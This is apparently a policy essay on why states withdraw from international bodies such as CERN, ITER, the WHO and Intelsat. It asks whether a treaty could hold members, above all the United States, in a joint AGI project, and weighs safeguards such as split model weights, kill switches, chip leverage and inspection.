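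The data cover 198 countries and 534 organizations, and include 488 exits from 1914 to 2022. About a fifth of these were suspensions imposed by the other members. The remaining 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year. The rate has not increased in recent years, although there are now many more organizations to leave.

That is fewer than one withdrawal per organization. CERN has had two, so its record is not unusually good by this measure, though it is older and has more members than many of the others. A count based on news reports will miss some exits by small states from obscure bodies.

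#### Who leaves, and why

In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's account, leaving is usually a last attempt to change an organization after votes and diplomacy have failed. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members. They are also more likely to leave when their power is declining, since they can expect to bargain from a weaker position later.

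By some calculations, states don't carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, but a threat can still get results. The United States announced in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, then won better terms and cancelled its departure before it took effect. Germany's 1996 threat to leave CERN worked in much the same way. Most organizations have a waiting period of six months to a year before a member can leave, which gives other members time to make an offer.

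Researchers disagree about whether nationalism leads states to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between nationalist governments and withdrawals, and noted that most nationalist governments stay in the organizations they belong to. Seung-Whan Choi re-examined the question in *Nationalism and Withdrawals from Intergovernmental Organizations* (2022) and concluded that nationalism does matter. They disagree partly about how to measure nationalism, which is harder than counting withdrawals.

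They also found that countries are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than other organizations. This suggests that a treaty could include real penalties without driving members out, but von Stein's argument applies again. Countries that dislike enforcement may never join such organizations, leaving as members those least likely to object.

#### What happens afterwards

About half of the states that leave come back, so Spain's return to CERN and the American return to ITER were fairly ordinary. Frequent returns make an exit less damaging to the organization, but they also weaken the deterrent to leaving, because a government that expects to be let back in has less to lose.

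One state's departure does not usually lead to others, though it can if that state is powerful. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed by 2017. A departure does not usually end the organization either. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) are sceptical of a general link between the two, although losing founding members raises the risk that an organization will end. An organization with one dominant payer may be more fragile than the paper's averages suggest.

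These statistics can't show whether treaties keep states committed better than annual budget votes do, because every organization in the data is based on a treaty. They also count only exits, so a member that stayed for thirty years but paid half its dues would look the same as one that paid in full.

### The American withdrawals of 2025–26

Recent US decisions have tested whether notice periods and reputation restrain a large state. In January 2025, the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to leave 66 more bodies.

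The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists all 66 bodies the United States is leaving, of which 31 belong to the United Nations and 35 do not. The list does not include ITER or CERN, though the United States has never been a member of CERN.

The break is smaller than the number 66 makes it sound. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful of those are on the list. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, funds and coalitions. Some of the UN entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so there is no membership to withdraw from. For the UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

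Its most important entry is probably the 1992 UN climate convention, the treaty that underlies the Paris agreement. The United States is the only country that has ever announced it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

#### What the notice periods achieved

The United States followed the formal timetable for withdrawing from both climate treaties. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records that the country gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025, effective 27 January 2026. It gave notice of withdrawal from the climate convention on 27 February 2026 and will remain a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

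In the meantime, the United States did not act like a member. Scientific American reported that it sent no delegation to the UN climate talks in Brazil in late 2025, while it was still a party to both treaties. According to the US health department's press release *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the government stopped funding the WHO and withdrew all its staff from the organization during the notice year. That year was supposed to give the WHO time to adjust, but the organization had to cut its next base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff.

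Notice periods had a greater effect in Trump's first term. He gave the WHO one year's notice in 2020, but Joe Biden took office before it ran out and cancelled the withdrawal. In June 2017 Trump announced that he would leave the Paris agreement. Members could not give notice for the first three years and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after Biden's election. The United States rejoined the following February, after 107 days outside. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so Trump needed only a year to leave again.

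The timing of the notice explains much of the difference. If a president gives notice at a random point in a four-year term, a one-year notice period has a 25% chance of running past the end of the term, and a two-year period has a 50% chance. A president who gives notice in the first week can complete a withdrawal with any notice period shorter than four years. CERN and ITER both allow members to leave in one to two years.

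#### The unpaid bill

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, which worried Congress when it considered membership in the 1940s. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* explains that Congress agreed to join only if the United States could leave on a year's notice, provided that its financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year." The other members accepted these terms. The exit right helped bring in the United States, which became the WHO's largest funder and used that right in 2025.

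The United States had not paid its WHO dues for 2024 or 2025 when its one-year notice of withdrawal ended, and it owed about $260 million, according to RNZ (2026). Just Security gives a much lower figure of $133 million or more. Both sums are small compared with the $1.28 billion the US government gave the WHO in 2022 and 2023, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*.

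The American government claims that the 1948 condition does not require it to pay before leaving. Just Security's legal analysis concludes that the condition does require this, so the United States is still a member. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told Michigan Public (2026) that leaving without paying was "unlawful" but that he saw nothing to stop the president. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a sovereign country was entitled to leave.

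In May 2026, a committee of all the WHO's members agreed to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if it still owed about $280 million (Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). Suspending a vote can put pressure on a state that wants to stay, but the United States had already stopped attending.

Past practice also suggests that the debt may never be paid in full. Seven Soviet-bloc countries announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving the WHO. The WHO refused to accept their withdrawal and listed them as inactive members. When they returned a few years later, they had to pay only a fraction of what they owed.

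The American government refused to pay the WHO a modest sum that Congress had made a condition of leaving. If it left ITER, it would owe $3.2 billion, more than ten times as much, and its partners should not count on collecting it. However, the ITER clause is clearer about what a departing member owes, and most of the money would go to American suppliers.

#### What reputation achieved

Concern for its reputation did not stop the United States from leaving these bodies, and its past exits gave it little reason to worry. It left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s and again in 2018, and its partners let it back in both times, in 2003 and 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

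Other countries also watch how organizations treat a powerful state that leaves. Argentina notified the WHO in March 2025 that it was withdrawing, two months after the United States did, although Argentina has no special right to withdraw. The other members could not agree on whether it was entitled to leave. According to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, they took note of the notification and decided that no further action was desirable for now.

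The administration has been more careful with organizations that give it power. It has not tried to leave the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see the same pattern in earlier decades. In terms of the model, the United States left the organizations where its government saw little value in staying, and differences in the cost of leaving seem to have mattered much less.

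One large state under one president is a narrow sample, and a reputation for unreliability may hurt smaller countries more. But a large project usually depends most on its largest funder, so the other members would lose the most by punishing that funder or refusing to let it return.

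## Whether a treaty would hold states in a joint AGI project

A treaty would probably hold states in a joint AGI project if they could not build AGI alone. It would do much less to hold the United States, which has the strongest AI companies and would pay the most under the most detailed proposal. An American departure would also do the most harm to the other members.

The record of physics laboratories is only a partial guide to whether states would honor an AGI treaty, because no member of CERN could take the collider for itself. A member of an AGI project might copy the finished system and use it against the others. The founders would therefore have to worry about theft and secret rival projects as well as unpaid contributions.

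### What the proposals say about money and exit

The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the AI research group Forethought published as a work in progress. It outlines a treaty in plain English. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop anyone in their countries from training the most advanced AI models without the project's approval, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

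Members would buy shares instead of paying annual dues. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would set aside 10% for all countries that follow its rules, including non-members, and sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no vote.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, the United States would invest $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion.

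Members might be able to leave the project even though the outline treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no such clause if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must give at least twelve months' notice. The outline also doesn't say what would happen to a departing member's shares, so a state might leave and keep collecting its part of the profits.

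The other members could never vote to enforce the treaty against the United States, because enforcement would take two-thirds of the votes and they would have at most 48%.

Forethought's note is inconsistent about how much consent the United States would need from its partners. The outline treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, but the summary says they also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and could amend the treaty alone under the outline.

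The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European laboratory. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, eight or nine times what CERN's members pay in three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and companies. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada.

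CFG would set up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, like Fusion for Energy. The EU can create such a body under its existing treaties, so national parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty, but the laboratory would still depend on later budget decisions.

#### What governments have started

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint AI laboratory called EFAI on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the first phase should bring together over €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help. Private partners have pledged €800 million of support over five years.

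The governments are still considering their main contribution, 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. CFG noted in early 2025 that private companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 advanced chips.

EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, simulation and new ways for machines to learn. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It is much smaller than CFG's proposal, and each country's participation still depends on its national procedures, so members have little to defect from yet.

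In October 2026, CERN agreed to develop an AI model for particle physics with the French company Mistral AI, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The model is a scientific tool, and neither side has given a budget.

#### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, treats departure very differently. The draft is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under the draft, a state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During those months, the state would have to help inspectors make sure it could not build dangerous AI afterwards.

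A state leaving the treaty would hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. Even after it left, members could take "Protective Actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

CERN's notice period gives the other members time to adjust their budgets. A notice period can also give inspectors time to disarm the state that is leaving. A joint AGI project could do this by requiring a member to give up its chips and its access to the project's models before it left. But a state that wanted to leave to build AGI would have a strong reason to refuse, and the other members would then have to threaten force or accept the refusal.

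### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought took much of its plan from Intelsat, an organization that governments created in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could not fall below 50.5%, however many states joined. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States had to win some European support. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

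The 1964 agreement on a global commercial communications satellite system made it easy for members to leave. Its text, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), allowed a member to leave on three months' notice. The member had to pay what it already owed and a sum for the future cost of contracts signed before it gave notice. If the member and the governing committee could not agree on that sum, the committee set it.

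A member could also decline to pay for cost overruns. The agreement obliged members to pay only their shares of an estimated $200 million. If the project needed more, other members could pay in place of one that refused and take over part of its share. A member that had paid $10 million for a 5% share would own 3.3% if the total rose to $300 million and it paid nothing more.

This is a better answer to underpayment than anything in the ITER Agreement, because a member that pays less also owns less and has fewer votes. It could give Congress a strong reason to pay for Forethought's project. Suppose the members owed 1,000 in total and the United States owed 520 of it. If the United States paid only 480, about 8% less than it owed, and nobody made up the difference, its share would fall to exactly half and it would lose its majority.

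Intelsat also had American money that did not depend on yearly votes in Congress. The United States took part through COMSAT, a company Congress created in 1962, which raised $200 million by selling shares. This more than covered the American contribution to Intelsat's first $200 million, which was about $120 million. An AGI project that sold its services could also raise money from investors, and would then depend less on annual appropriations and assessed contributions.

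#### How the members renegotiated

The 1964 terms were temporary. The United States wanted a quick agreement while it had a large technical lead, and it accepted that the permanent terms would probably be less favourable. The members hoped to have the permanent terms in force by January 1970. They began negotiating in February 1969, agreed on the text in May 1971 and brought it into force in February 1973.

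The delay did not interrupt the project, because the temporary agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it. The ITER design agreement had no such rule, so the United States could leave in 1998 by not renewing it.

The permanent INTELSAT agreement reduced American power considerably. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT had to give up managing the system by 1979. Decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could still block most of them unless all but three of the governors were in favor.

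The United States therefore kept its promise to share power, which is encouraging for Forethought's plan. But in 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, so it could not have run a global system alone.

The leading country in a joint AGI project might need its partners less over time. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to grow. Yet the outline treaty postpones the permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The other founders would be safer if they settled the permanent voting rules before joining.

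Intelsat's rules on rivals also became weaker. The first agreement aimed at a single global system. The second let a member set up separate satellites after consulting the others, who could only make recommendations. It did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security. A similar exemption would make an AGI treaty nearly worthless, because a government could say that almost any advanced AI programme was for national security.

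At least one member left under the exit clause as written. United Nations treaty records show that the Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and ceased to be a member on 10 December. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organization until 2001. By then, regional satellites and undersea cables had taken much of its business, and the end of the Cold War had removed one of the main American reasons for supporting it.

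### What a collider cannot teach about AGI

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on one large disk drive. A government that copied the file could run the model without the project, though it would need many chips to do so. By contrast, a state that leaves CERN can keep the published results and its physicists' knowledge, but it cannot take the 27 km tunnel.

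Copying also changes when members are most likely to leave. A member that left ITER just before the reactor worked would gain little, because it would lose access to the experiments it had helped pay for. An AGI project might be most vulnerable just before it succeeds, when the partners have paid for most of the research and one more step could give a single member control of the result. A five-year project would face fewer elections and budget votes than ITER, but its last year could be riskier than the first four together.

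CERN's members also have little reason to keep its results from each other, since knowing the mass of the Higgs boson doesn't help one country defeat another. AGI could do research, run companies and plan military operations, so the first country to have it could gain from keeping it from the others.

A state could also try to build a rival programme without leaving the project. A second Large Hadron Collider would take many years to build, and everyone would see it. But American companies already train advanced AI models, so the main elements of a rival AGI programme exist before the joint project begins. A government might pay its contributions on time while secretly encouraging one company to continue.

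Private money also weakens a government's threat to withhold its contribution to a joint project, because AI development would continue elsewhere. When Congress stopped funding the Superconducting Super Collider, the work ended because nobody else would pay for it. For AI, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports the four companies' combined spending plans for buildings and equipment. Not all of that is for AI, but CFG's entire three-year budget would be only about a twentieth of it.

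European governments also rely heavily on private investors. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, the Commission wants to create up to seven large computing centres with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. A treaty between governments would not oblige those investors to stay.

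Governments can still withhold things that companies need, such as electricity connections, export licences or permission to build. For a joint AGI project, these powers may matter more than members' annual contributions. The treaty would have to commit members to use these powers against companies working outside the project, including their own.

The balance between members would also be worse than at CERN, where no member pays more than about a fifth of the budget. If the United States paid 52% of an AGI project's costs, it could demand a very large cut before the others would be financially better off without it.

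### Notice periods and fast progress

AI systems could change a great deal during the 12 to 24 months' notice that CERN and ITER require. Researchers often measure these systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this length has been doubling roughly every four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months.

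If the trend holds, the length of the tasks AI systems can do will double three times during a 12-month notice period and six times during a 24-month one. If systems can do a 16-hour task at the start of the period, they would be able to do about three weeks of work after one year and about half a year of work after two.

The trend may not hold, and the measurements are becoming less certain. METR, the research group behind the measure, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. At that slower rate, task lengths would grow by a factor of about 4 in one year and 13 in two, instead of 8 and 64.

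Fast progress makes a notice period more valuable if the departing state keeps obeying the treaty until it leaves. Two years' notice might cover the whole dangerous period, from the first systems that could do most AI research to AGI itself. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make better AI systems. The other members could use the notice period to improve security, negotiate or prepare a response.

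If a state breaks the treaty by starting its own AGI project during the notice period, its notice warns the other members but may not delay the project. Suppose a country needs 18 months to build AGI alone and must give 12 months' notice before leaving. If it starts only after leaving, it finishes 30 months after giving notice. If it starts secretly on the day it gives notice, it finishes after 18 months, as it would have without a notice period.

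A state with a copy of the project's model could finish much sooner. It might also give notice only when it was nearly ready, or give none.

The founders could instead bar withdrawal for an initial period, as both CERN and ITER did. A ten-year bar would be long compared with most forecasts of the time needed to build AGI. It would also prevent a newly elected government from lawfully leaving in its first months. But it would not stop a member from running a secret programme, and a careful government might refuse to join a project that it could not leave if the work became unsafe.

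### A member that expects to win

The usual penalties for breaking a treaty work only if the other members can still impose them. A state with a "decisive strategic advantage", AI researchers' term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the rest, would not have to worry much about its debts or its reputation. Forethought's report on Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against such a state.

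This also changes a state's calculation before it has won. In an invented example, a state gets 100 by staying in the project. If it defects and tries to build AGI alone, it gets 1,000 for success and loses 50 for failure. Defecting is better on average if its chance of success is above about 14%.

If the other members threaten sanctions that raise the loss from failure to 500, the country should defect only if its chance of success is above 40%. The threat helps deter defection even though nobody could carry it out against a winner, because the country does not know in advance whether it will win.

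A country with a 5% chance of success would stay in either case. Most of the founding members Forethought proposes are probably closer to that position than to the American one. If they left, they would lose their votes and their access to the project's most advanced technology, and they would have little to replace it.

A treaty may also make the leading country less willing to take risks. If its rivals have agreed to stop training advanced models, it has less reason to fear that they will build AGI first while it waits. Its own citizens may prefer a project with foreign checks to one controlled entirely by their president. Forethought lists those checks as one reason for the United States to join.

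But the case for joining is stronger than the case for staying to the end, because partners' money and chips are most useful before the costs have been paid and the data centres are full. Forethought argues that threats against the United States need not be very credible because the plan asks little of it. That may be true when the United States is deciding whether to sign, but it is much less convincing once the country could gain sole control of AGI by breaking the treaty.

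### Safeguards other than law

#### Money paid in advance

Members could pay several years' contributions into a common fund before work began. This would prevent underpayment during those years, because a legislature cannot withhold money it has already paid. The fund would have to hold the cash itself, since Congress can cancel money it has appropriated but not yet paid out, as it did with public broadcasting.

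The treaty could also say that a member forfeits its share of the fund if it leaves. Losing $20 billion would matter a great deal to the Netherlands but very little to a government that expected to control AGI. Raising the money would be hard in any case. Congress refused to provide $5.5 billion at once for the Super Collider, and an AGI project might need a hundred times as much from Washington.

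#### Dispersed data centres and kill switches

Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the American government took over the data centres on its territory, the partners would still have the rest.

That might not be enough. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would happen otherwise. If the project had ten times the computing power of its largest outside competitor, the American half alone would have five times as much as that competitor. The other half would be spread over several countries, which would have to agree quickly on how to use it. Spreading it out also gives spies more sites to attack.

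The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The switches would help if a member began a takeover before it had copied the model, but a host with soldiers at the site could try to disconnect the switches first.

If any member can use a shutdown switch alone, it could shut the project down by mistake or to win an argument. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such shutdown that year would be about 17%. Requiring two or three governments to agree would reduce that risk but would slow an emergency shutdown.

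#### Splitting the model

The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, if engineers can make this work. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree to unlock them. The United States would need five other founders to agree, and any six of the others could unlock the weights without it.

This would protect a stored model better than one in use. Chips normally have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so whoever controls the data centre might find a way to copy the weights then. Secure hardware can make copying harder, but it would have to withstand a government that held the machines.

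The project would probably hire an American company, and even if the weights were split, that company's engineers would know which methods had worked. With that knowledge, a government that could not unlock the model might still be able to train another more cheaply than the first.

#### Chips

Several founding members make things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other products essential to the industry. These countries could threaten to stop deliveries if the United States left.

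The threat of an embargo would weaken as the project progressed. Chips already delivered would keep working, and Forethought's report on Intelsat notes that American dependence could end once the United States owned enough of them to develop AGI. An embargo would also hurt the companies that imposed it.

TSMC, which makes the most advanced AI chips, is in Taiwan. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so the founders would lack direct control over the most important supplier. Taiwan also relies on American military support and would be unlikely to lead an embargo against the United States.

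A joint AGI project could use chip supply to discourage members from leaving. Members could buy advanced chips, while countries that broke the project's rules would be shut out of AI-related trade. For a smaller country with no chip industry, this could be a much stronger deterrent to leaving than anything in the CERN Convention.

#### Inspection

Enforcing the ban on outside training would require inspectors. Under the outline treaty, members would need permission to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, or basic calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip might do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the limit. They would draw well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which would make the site hard to hide.

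More efficient training methods would make it easier to hide a training run. Forethought discusses a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that case, 100 chips could do the equivalent training in about three days. The project could lower the limit, as the outline allows, but it would then have to inspect a huge number of ordinary data centres.

Inspection is therefore most useful while advanced training still needs very large sites. Even then, inspectors would have to check what the sites were used for, because someone could secretly run a forbidden project in a legal data centre.

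#### A host that cannot leave

A ban on withdrawal by the host, like ITER's, would be less useful in an AGI project, because the host could seize the most valuable technology in the world without formally leaving. Europe, which hosts ITER, has little to gain by seizing an unfinished fusion reactor.

A host with little ability to use AGI alone, such as a small country without a major AI company, would be safer. The United States and its companies would probably object. Forethought would put half of the computing power in the United States, partly because the project would otherwise be less attractive to the US government. This concession makes American membership possible, but it would also make an American takeover easier.

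### When nobody can stop the project

Holding the members together could create another danger. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved itself quickly enough. The full note, *AGI and World Government*, explains that such a project would be more powerful if progress was fast and sustained, and if the project depended little on outsiders.

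A treaty that bound everyone to the project and banned competitors would remove two ordinary checks on it. Members could not leave if the project's managers abused their power or ignored safety problems, and no independent laboratory could show a better way. Congress could at least cancel the Super Collider, and a failed AGI project could do far more damage than an unfinished tunnel.

The founders could respond by making it easy to stop the project but hard to leave with its technology. A member that lost confidence could withdraw its money and staff if it took no weights and accepted inspections. Running the most powerful models could require the consent of most founders, while a smaller number could pause them. Splitting the weights already has some of this effect, because if it takes six of nine founders to unlock a model, any four can prevent it by refusing.

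A pause would work only if the ban on outside training stayed in force. Otherwise, companies would resume the race with whatever they had learned. A minority could also threaten a pause to demand a larger share of the profits. Forethought still tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives, but it lists the concentration of power among its main worries.

### The case for inspectors first

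Some supporters of AI regulation would start with limits on dangerous systems and an agency to enforce them. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. They argue that enforcement is the main thing missing, and that a new public laboratory would probably just add another competitor to the race.

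They make a good case for finding out whether inspectors can detect secret training runs before governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a joint AGI project. The project could not have the monopoly it promises without that ability. If inspectors can detect secret runs, governments could limit dangerous AI without first merging their programmes. If inspectors cannot, members of a joint project could cheat undetected.

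An inspectorate would also require less of governments at the start, since they would not have to choose a host, divide shares or persuade rival companies to work together. But it would produce no technology or profits to share, so a country that was behind might refuse to accept permanent limits unless the leading countries offered it something else in return.

Inspectors would still depend on governments to act on what they found. In January 2003, after the IAEA had found North Korea in breach of its obligations, the country announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Other governments had almost four years' warning but did not stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.
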